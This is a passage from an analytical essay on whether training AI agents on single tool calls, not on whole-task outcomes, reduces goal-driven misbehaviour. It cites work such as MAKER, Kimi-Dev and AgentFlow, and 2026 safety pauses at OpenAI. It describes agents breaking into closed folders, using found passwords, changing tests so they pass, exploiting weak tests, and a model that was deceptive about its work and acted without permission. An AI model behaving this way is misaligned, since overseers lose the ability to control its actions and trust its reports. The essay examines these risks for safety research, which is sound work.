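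Voting therefore corrects occasional slips much better than shared misconceptions. If a copy of the file-finder occasionally miscopies a file name, the other copies will outvote it. If every copy mistakes the same function for the one that formats the dates, they will all name the same wrong file, and the patch-writer will get the wrong input. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how errors carry forward in this way in a five-step tax workflow, where a wrong classification at the start can distort the jurisdiction, the rate and the exemptions.

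### A million moves without an error

The most impressive demonstration of voting uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all of them correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model.

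MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the general strategy, the present position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. A program samples answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance of choosing correctly is

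1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model were 99% accurate on each move, a lead of three votes would give only about a 34% chance of a perfect game, while a lead of four would give about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs need only slightly more voting per step. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because their model was wrong about once in 1,000 moves when its answers were short.

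They also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because they took either as a sign of confusion. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) was wrong. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Li and Hai found nearly the opposite. The difference is probably because the model could work out every move from its instructions, so most of its errors were slips. A few moves were still much harder for it than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

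The puzzle suits this method in almost every way. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the moves were nearly equal in difficulty, everything relevant to a move fitted into a short prompt, and a program could compare answers exactly. They used the puzzle to test execution, which they distinguish from insight, the invention of a plan. In their early experiments on multiplying large numbers, models proposed and voted on ways to divide the problem, with promising results. Software repair is much less like the puzzle, because the contents of one file can change what needs to be done. MAKER also used a general-purpose model without further training, so its success supports dividing work into small steps but is not direct evidence about tool-level training.

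### Fixed workflow or free-running agent

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied both approaches to software repair. Moonshot AI's model learned to fix bugs, by naming the files to change and writing a patch, and to write tests that reproduce bugs. In reinforcement learning, a patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the reference tests. A test received 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed once the real fix was in place. The 5 May test would receive nothing under this rule, because it passes on the faulty code. The model finished each subtask in a single response, so no later action could affect the reward. For a patch, however, the result of the subtask is nearly the result of the whole job.

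In the fixed workflow, the model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue. A program ran the patches against the tests and submitted the patch that did best. This workflow solved 60.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recorded trajectories from another company's agent and let it choose its own actions, and it solved 48.6%.

That comparison favors the workflow, which had 40 patches to choose from while the agent had one attempt. With one patch and one test, the workflow solved 48.0%, about the same as the agent. The agent benefited more from repeated attempts. At least one of ten agent attempts succeeded on 74.0% of the issues, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. A fixed plan seems to work nearly as well as an agent on bugs that suit the plan, but it solves fewer of the others.

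Training on short subtasks also prepared the model well for long tasks. After this training, the model needed about 8 million tokens of agent trajectories to match the original base model's best single-attempt score, which the base model had needed about 400 million tokens to reach. It also kept making progress beyond 70 turns, while the base model levelled off at around 50. The subtasks don't account for all of this improvement, because the preparation also included roughly 150 billion tokens of other training, some of it on synthetic examples of agents at work. A version with only that earlier training caught up with the subtask-trained model after training on 200 trajectories.

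This result raises a safety concern because a component with good short-horizon skills is also a good starting point for a long-horizon agent. Anyone who has the component's parameters can convert it with fairly little further training.

### Work that doesn't divide

Ngo doubted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), his response to Drexler's report, that most complex work could be divided like this. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed that impression through reading and conversation, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays.

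Ngo accepted that advanced AI might consist of modules, but he objected to having people specify what each module does and how the modules communicate, because systems that learn their own internal structure usually perform better. Many services would also need the same abilities, so merging them would be more efficient. He argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and hard to combine weak ones into something competitive.

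*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how dividing work among agents affects performance. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. The table shows how far the teams' average success rate was above or below the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

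| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −70% | −39% |

Teams did better at financial analysis because several agents could research different sources at once, but the planning tasks had to be done one step at a time. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so dividing the work may help less as models improve.

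This supports Ngo on sequential work, but the software results come from only 20 issues per configuration. The team members were also general-purpose agents that had to share a budget and explain their work to one another, which involves more overhead than a program that passes a file name to a patch-writer.

Carlsmith claims that much of the research that would help with AI alignment doesn't need AI systems with especially long-term goals, which partly answers Ngo. Checking a proof or running an experiment that someone has already designed can take an afternoon, even if the whole project takes years. Tool-level components could do a lot of this valuable work even if they couldn't do every kind of research. But someone still has to decide which experiment to run next, and that decision draws on the overall understanding that Ngo thought was hard to divide.

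### Who or what decides the next step

The orchestrator makes that decision, so the goal pursuit that developers keep out of the components may move into it. How much moves depends on the kind of orchestrator. One example is a repair in which the file-finder reports that the system denied it access to a folder.

If an engineer is in charge, she can ask the customer whether the folder is closed on purpose. The goal is then hers, and she can be held responsible for how she pursues it. But having a person in charge is slower, and Ngo expected efficiency to push people out of this role. He suggested that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice has no reason to remain in the process. He feared that the AI system left in charge might then receive an unbounded goal, such as maximizing shareholder value.

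Fixed code does whatever its programmer wrote, such as trying twice and then stopping. A service run this way hardly pursues the repair, judged by its overall behaviour, because it can persist only in ways that someone foresaw. MAKER is one such system. Its program collects votes until one answer is far enough ahead, but if someone glued a disk to its peg, the program would keep listing moves that no longer worked.

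A general language model instructed to manage the repair can handle situations that nobody foresaw, but it also brings habits from its earlier training, which may have included outcome rewards. A developer could train every component on single tool calls and then give control to a model that had learned elsewhere to get around refusals. Clear instructions may restrain that model, as they did in the shutdown tests, but only for obstacles the instructions mention.

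The orchestrator most likely to pursue the goal is one trained on the outcomes of completed tasks. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with such an orchestrator, called AgentFlow. A planner chooses the next sub-goal and tool, an executor makes the tool call, a verifier checks whether the system has enough information to stop, and a generator writes the answer. All four are copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only the planner is trained further. A judge marks the final answer right or wrong, and every decision the planner made gets the same mark.

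The table shows average accuracy over six sets of search, reasoning and mathematics problems. The other three modules were the same in every row.

| Planner | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o, a much larger model, no further training | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitating GPT-4o's recorded decisions | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome rewards | 55.7 |

Training one module on outcomes therefore improved performance about three times as much as replacing it with a much larger model. But the 36-point gap between outcome training and imitation is a poor measure of what a long horizon adds, because imitation made the planner far worse than it was untrained. Li and colleagues think that copying recorded decisions kept the planner from adapting to live tool results. They did not test a planner trained inside the live system on a judge's approval of each decision.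 That test would show whether a planner needs outcome rewards or only practice in the live system.

The paper's examples show the trained planner adapting to obstacles. In one, the untrained planner kept repeating the same error, while the trained one failed twice and then found another approach. On medical questions, training cut Google searches from 66.2% of the planner's tool calls to 10.9%, and the planner relied mostly on Wikipedia instead. The same flexibility could lead it to get around an obstacle by opening a folder that is closed to it.

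Keeping the other modules frozen doesn't prevent that. An outcome-trained planner can learn which requests make them produce a result that counts as success, as the model in MONA's loan experiment learned to influence a frozen partner. In the repair service, the planner might learn that the tests pass when it asks the patch-writer to "bring the tests into line with the current output". The patch-writer would be doing one bounded task competently, without pursuing any outcome for the repair as a whole.

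### Choosing a system by its results

Outcomes can shape a service even when nobody trains the orchestrator. Suppose a developer writes two sets of instructions for a prompted orchestrator and tests each on the same 200 bugs, 20 of which involve a closed folder. Both versions repair 144 of the other 180 bugs. The first version stops at the closed folders and reports them, so it repairs 72% of all the bugs. The second, which includes the line "if one route fails, find another", gets into the folders and repairs 12 more bugs, for a total of 78%. The developer keeps the second version. The service now gets round refusals because the developer chose the instructions that led to more repairs, even though the components' parameters haven't changed and each component learned only from single calls.

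A program that writes and tests thousands of prompts applies much more pressure of this kind than a developer who compares two. Developers also apply it when they choose how many components to use, in what order and with which models. Kim and colleagues offer a statistical model for making these choices, which correctly predicted the best-performing arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

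Carlsmith expects selection to exert much less pressure than training updates, and says the same of "grad student descent", in which researchers try different learning algorithms and keep the ones that work best. This view seems reasonable for hidden long-term goals, which a few rounds of selection are unlikely to produce. It is less reassuring about workarounds, because one line in a prompt can produce them.

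One advantage of prompts is that people can read them, so a reviewer could notice the line about finding another route and delete it. The developer could also count a correct report of a closed folder as a success. The first version would then score 164 out of 200, or 82%, and beat the second.

A service can also select by results during a job, as Kimi-Dev does when it runs 40 patches against its tests. This can make rare misbehaviour more likely to affect the output, whereas voting makes it less likely. Suppose each patch independently has a 1% chance of passing by exploiting a weakness in the tests. If a program could compare patches directly, a majority vote among three would choose such a patch about 0.03% of the time. Among 40 patches, there is a 33% chance that at least one is an exploit, and the tests will rate it as highly as a real fix. If no honest patch passes, the service will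 submit the exploit.

Giving up this kind of selection would considerably reduce performance. Yang and colleagues found that using three generated tests to choose among three patches worked better than a majority vote among 40 patches. A service could keep the tests and have a separate reviewer read the winning patch without seeing its test score.

### Keeping the goal in one place

Confining goal pursuit to the orchestrator still makes a system easier to control. If the orchestrator can't access files or run commands directly, it can act only through requests to components. Anyone who reads the log can see a request to change the tests, and a program can block it. When a single agent does everything, a decision to change the tests might appear only as one edit among hundreds.

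The components have also never been rewarded for finished repairs, so such rewards can't have taught the file-finder to comply if the orchestrator tells it to search the settings for a password. But the file-finder will refuse only if its training included such requests and scored refusal as correct. Otherwise, tool-level training may produce a component that carries out any well-formed request, including those from an orchestrator with bad aims. Ngo raised this danger in 2019. An overseer that had learned to combine modules for arbitrary tasks could use them for its own goals, and it would probably need very long training episodes to learn to manage complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, so the question is again whether that work can be divided without losing too much performance.

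Meyerson and colleagues see further safety benefits in very small steps. A model that sees only one step has a narrow view of the world and little influence over it, so developers can isolate and audit it more easily. Small models can do most of the work, which avoids some of the risks of powerful ones. They also argue that agents working independently on each step would find it harder to collude. That is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model. Li and Hai measured shared errors rather than misconduct, but copies that have all learned to treat a refusal as a fault to work around would presumably all vote for the workaround. A reviewer from a different model family would be a better safeguard.

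All of this depends on the components keeping the jobs that people gave them. Ngo pointed out that if any useful piece of computation could be a "service", each lobe of a human brain would count as one, and dividing a system into services would make it no safer than an undivided agent. The separation is easiest to lose when one model fills every role under different instructions. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model as the planner and left the other copies unchanged. If a company saved money by running every component on one set of parameters, each update that made the orchestrator better at finishing jobs would also change the file-finder and the patch-writer.

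## Do developers have a reason to adopt it?

A company might run every component on one set of parameters to save money, without thinking about safety. It will choose a training method in much the same way, scoring single calls if that gives it a better or cheaper product. Single-call scoring does so for some kinds of work, mainly because a developer has to run a whole job before scoring the finished result.

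### What single-call scores save

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model for long research and tool-using tasks. To improve the model's web searching, the team had it attempt 32 questions eight times each before every update. Each attempt could use up to 300 tool calls, so one update could require up to 76,800 calls. One of the team's tests allows 12 hours on a dedicated high-end processor for each machine-learning competition. Eight attempts at a task that long, scored by their results, could use 96 processor-hours.

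Attempts also differ in length, and processors that finish early sit idle while the others catch up. Kuaishou's *Klear-AgentForge* split its machines into one group that ran attempts and another that trained the model, so that neither had to wait. It also had to run many sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) at once. Reference matching on recorded histories needs none of this equipment, because it doesn't run the calls.

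The model also learns nothing from outcome rewards when every attempt fails. If 1% of attempts at a hard repair succeed, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and under GRPO the other groups leave the model unchanged. By contrast, if the model gets a single call right 60% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong calls. The Shanghai team avoided this problem by training on questions that an earlier version of the model answered correctly only some of the time.

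Even when some attempts succeed, luck in the later steps makes it hard to tell how much the earlier ones helped. If a better opening search raises the chance of a repair from 50% to 55%, a developer would need roughly 1,600 attempts with each search to detect the difference reliably. Training algorithms have to average out the same noise, even though they don't run significance tests. But someone who knows which file contained the bug can recognize the better search at once.

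A component with one bounded job can also be small and therefore cheap to run, like the 1.5-billion-parameter kitchen planner. Predictable single calls are most valuable where mistakes are hard to undo. If a wrong database deletion costs $10,000 to fix, lowering the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 saves $9 per deletion on average, which would pay for a lot of careful labelling.

### Why developers still reward finished jobs

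A company that trains only on single tool calls is improving something its customers rarely see. A customer with a broken export button wants it fixed, and will compare repair services by how many bugs they fix. Most benchmarks that companies advertise also count finished tasks. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book about AI risk, AI companies are trying to make their models more agent-like because users want it and "it makes business sense".

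The Shanghai team gives a technical reason for training on whole tasks. It found that imitation was not enough for tool use, because the main failures went beyond badly formatted calls. A wrong call may not cause visible trouble until many turns later, and a model that stops too soon can sound fluent while leaving the job unfinished. The team concluded that reinforcement learning has to optimize complete trajectories "rather than isolated assistant turns".

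References can also take a lot of engineering time. If an engineer needs two minutes to judge a call, marking a 300-call job takes 10 hours, and the marks apply only to those calls. A test suite might take a day to write, but it can then score any number of attempts. If a tool's maker later renames an argument, every reference that uses the old name becomes wrong. For open-ended work, such as designing a new feature, the engineer would first have to decide what a good next call looks like. Using an AI judge takes less engineering time, but its ratings are less reliable.

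A developer who accepts these drawbacks still has to worry about competitors, because adding outcome training later can take little effort. For its final round of tool-calling training, the Shanghai team used only 64 hard tasks, most of which the model had nearly completed, and reused them over a few training steps. The team reports large gains from imitation and reinforcement learning together, so it is unclear how much those 64 tasks contributed. But Kimi-Dev also needed little further training to become an agent, and a rival with access to a good component's parameters could turn it into an agent the same way.

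### What developers do in practice

Developers commonly combine short-horizon training with outcome rewards, as the Kuaishou team did. The Shanghai team began with imitation, then trained separate teacher models for different subjects, and then transferred the teachers' skills to a single model.

The table shows scores for the starting model, the model after imitation and the final model.

| Test | Start | After imitation | Final |
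|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| VitaBench (delivery, shop and travel tasks) | 26.0 | 37.3 | 38.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 70.2 | 68.7 | 80.6 |
| HLE with tools (expert-level questions) | 47.4 | 41.6 | 47.6 |

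On the first four tests, imitation produced most of the improvement, even though its training signal has a horizon of one step. But the examples were about 100,000 long trajectories, and the team had selected many of them by result. For example, it removed searches that ended in a wrong answer and kept only competition entries that scored well. The outcome of the job therefore influenced which calls the model copied.

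The team's scoring of tool-calling attempts looks more like tool-level training than it is. An attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 or 0, and an AI judge also checks what share of a list of requirements it met. This second score affects only failed attempts:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × requirements advantage (failed attempts only)

Suppose one of four attempts at the date bug succeeds, and the others meet three-quarters, half and a quarter of the requirements. The outcome advantages are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The requirements score changes the advantages of the three failures to about +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19, so training no longer discourages the failure that met the most requirements. The partial credit applies to the whole attempt, so a call that broke into a closed folder would get some of it if the break-in helped to meet a requirement.

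The last stage, called on-policy distillation, is much closer to tool-level training. The model being trained (the student) works through a task itself, and at each token, training moves its probabilities closer to those of the teacher for that subject. The training signal for each token depends only on the text written so far, so changing what happens after a call doesn't change the signal for that call. Because the student is continuing its own text, it also learns what the teacher would do after the student's mistakes.

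However, the teachers for searching and tool calling had learned from outcome rewards, so the student could pick up any workarounds they had learned. A developer could use the same method with a teacher that had never received such rewards, and that teacher can still be capable. The Shanghai team trained its science teacher entirely by imitation, and the teacher scored 54.3 on a set of research-level science problems, compared with 2.5 for the starting model and 40.0 for the final model. But most of the teacher's training examples had led to correct answers, and a model has fewer chances to get around a refusal when answering expert-level science questions than when working with a customer's files.

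Some products only need short outputs. For example, an editor that suggests the next line of code can learn from whether the programmer accepts the suggestion a few seconds later. The developer of such a product could adopt tool-level training without giving up any longer task the product needs to do. But the safety benefit would be small, because a component that only suggests lines has few chances to pursue a goal.

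### Drexler and Gwern on competition

Drexler argued that commercial and military competition gives people little reason to build general, self-modifying agents. Buyers care about what a service does, how reliable it is and what it costs. A developer who builds services from separate components can test each one, reuse those that work well, and have independent components check one another. In his view, combining these abilities in one agent makes the engineering harder without giving customers anything more. But he conceded that the same services would make such an agent easier to build, and that so many people want one that somebody will probably succeed "unless actively prevented".

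The pseudonymous essayist Gwern takes nearly the opposite view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He compares agents with "tool AIs", which give people information and let them act on it. One of his arguments is that human supervision limits speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. He also describes computer-assisted chess, where the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding games, and their role later shrank mostly to preparing openings.

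Drexler accepts part of this argument. He expects people to hand over fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but to keep strategic ones. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and choosing between them needn't take long. People can also agree on rapid responses in advance, as American planners have done with nuclear strategy.

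Suppose each of the repair service's 300 calls takes 10 seconds and approving a call takes a minute. Approving every call would stretch a 50-minute job to almost six hours, while approving three important decisions would add only three minutes. Drexler's division works well if someone can tell in advance which decisions are important. But opening a closed folder would look like a tactical call, taking a few seconds in the middle of the job, and it could have more serious consequences than anything the engineer approved. With Drexler's division, people could stay in charge without falling far behind, but there would still be about a hundred calls between one approval and the next, and the service needs some way to keep goal pursuit out of those.

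Much of Gwern's argument about speed does not apply to tool-level training, because people judge the calls during training. The finished component can make calls without waiting for a person, and a program can decide what runs next.

Gwern's other argument is a bigger problem for single-call training. He claims that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, experimenters who adjust a trial as results come in can sometimes gain 50% or more over a simple fixed design. A file-finder trained on single calls can still choose its own searches. But it can't reliably learn which searches are worth making for what they reveal later, unless the scorer can tell in advance which ones will be informative.

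Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. He adds that this assumes enough training data for the agent to learn when not to act. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show why that condition matters, since whole-task training made their model worse at coding when turns ran short. But they fixed this by varying the turn limits, while keeping outcome rewards. This supports Gwern's argument over the longer run, since developers can often correct an agent's weaknesses without giving up what makes it an agent.

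One reply to Gwern is that learning to predict fixed data builds ability so efficiently that agents may need only a little outcome training on top. The gains from imitation in Shanghai are consistent with this. But the reply doesn't help the commercial case for tool-level training, because developers can add a little outcome training cheaply.

Developers already discourage some kinds of persistence for ordinary business reasons. When the Shanghai team trained its model to search, it deducted points for repeated queries and for continuing beyond a set number of rounds, so that the model would stop once it had enough information. This makes the model less wasteful, but it could also encourage shortcuts, such as using a password found in a settings file, which may save several rounds of searching.

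### The advice from MONA's designers

MONA's designers did not recommend using it for the systems of early 2025. Models at the time showed little ability to carry out the multi-step reward hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. A developer would have paid for approval ratings and lost some useful strategies to prevent a problem that had hardly appeared.

Models have since become much better at long tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out plans with many steps, but developers may still not need MONA. A reviewer could have recognized the copied library and the changed clock in OpenAI's training records as cheating, and a developer can try to correct the reward for hacks like these while still training on whole tasks. MONA is more valuable when every step of a plan looks harmless and reviewers can't say what was wrong with the plan even afterward.

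### The price of long horizons in 2026

Training a model for long-running tasks created extra safety work for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of such a model. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It did not give up on long-running models, and restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment on long tasks, monitoring whole trajectories and giving users more control.

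In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes some of the burdens on the company. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters until it had assessed each use. The stricter security required a lot of engineering and delayed research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

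A second halt followed in September, after an internal research model got limited access to the internet. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had therefore trained a model it couldn't sell, partly because of the kind of behaviour that tool-level training is meant to prevent. It planned to put the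 same base model through more reinforcement learning.

Tool-level training on recorded histories would have avoided some of these setbacks, because a model can't break out of a training environment if nobody runs its calls. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a developer would still have to test a component with working tools before selling it. The pauses also affected only OpenAI's most capable models. A company that trains a small file-finder has less to gain from this method because it doesn't face the same setbacks.

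### Safety cases and better graders

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarizes guidelines for safer reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September. OpenAI recommends that developers clean their training data, penalize attempts to exploit the training environment, and avoid rewarding hacks. It also recommends that they keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and monitor training closely enough to stop a run before it does harm. The summary includes no recommendation to shorten the training horizon. OpenAI's approach keeps rewarding long work, but scores it better and contains the model more securely.

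The guidelines also refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It accepted that these requirements slow its model releases.

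A demanding safety case could make tool-level training more attractive. An inspector could check that no later event affects the score for a call, which is much easier than showing that a model trained on thousands of varied whole tasks never learned to get round refusals. But this would establish only one premise of the safety case, and the developer would still have to explain what the component had learned from its earlier training and teacher, and how the service around it behaves. A safety case might also show that an outcome-trained model is acceptable if the sandbox and monitoring are good enough, and then the developer would have little reason to change the training.

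### Who pays for the damage

Suppose a repair service handles 100,000 jobs a month and earns $5 for each one it finishes. If tool-level training lowers its success rate by four percentage points, the service loses $20,000 a month. Suppose also that the outcome-trained version causes one serious break-in per million jobs, that each break-in costs $200,000, and that tool-level training would prevent them all. Preventing them would save an expected $20,000 a month, which equals the lost earnings. If the success rate fell by 15 points, roughly the gap on phone tasks in *UI-S1*, break-ins would have to be almost four times as common or as expensive to justify the change.

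A company will make this calculation only if it expects to pay for the damage. It may bear little of the cost of harm to another organization unless a court or a contract makes it pay. The possible exposure is large. Singh reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents. Greater liability would give developers a reason to prevent such activity, but they would choose the cheapest method that worked. If better graders prevented the same break-ins without losing any jobs, liability alone wouldn't lead anyone to adopt tool-level training.

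Existing law doesn't clearly favour it either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bases many of its duties on what a system is used for, and its stricter duties for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computing went into training. Neither criterion depends on how many later steps can affect a reward, so shortening that horizon wouldn't change a developer's duties.

No developer appears to have announced that it uses tool-level training as a safety measure. A shared standard could make adoption easier, because a company that accepted weaker performance would no longer lose customers to rivals that hadn't. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form an AI safety standards body by early 2027. If such a body limited training horizons, its inspectors would have to examine every round of training up to release, because a final round on a few dozen whole tasks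 would be easy to miss and could bring back the rewards that earlier rounds left out.
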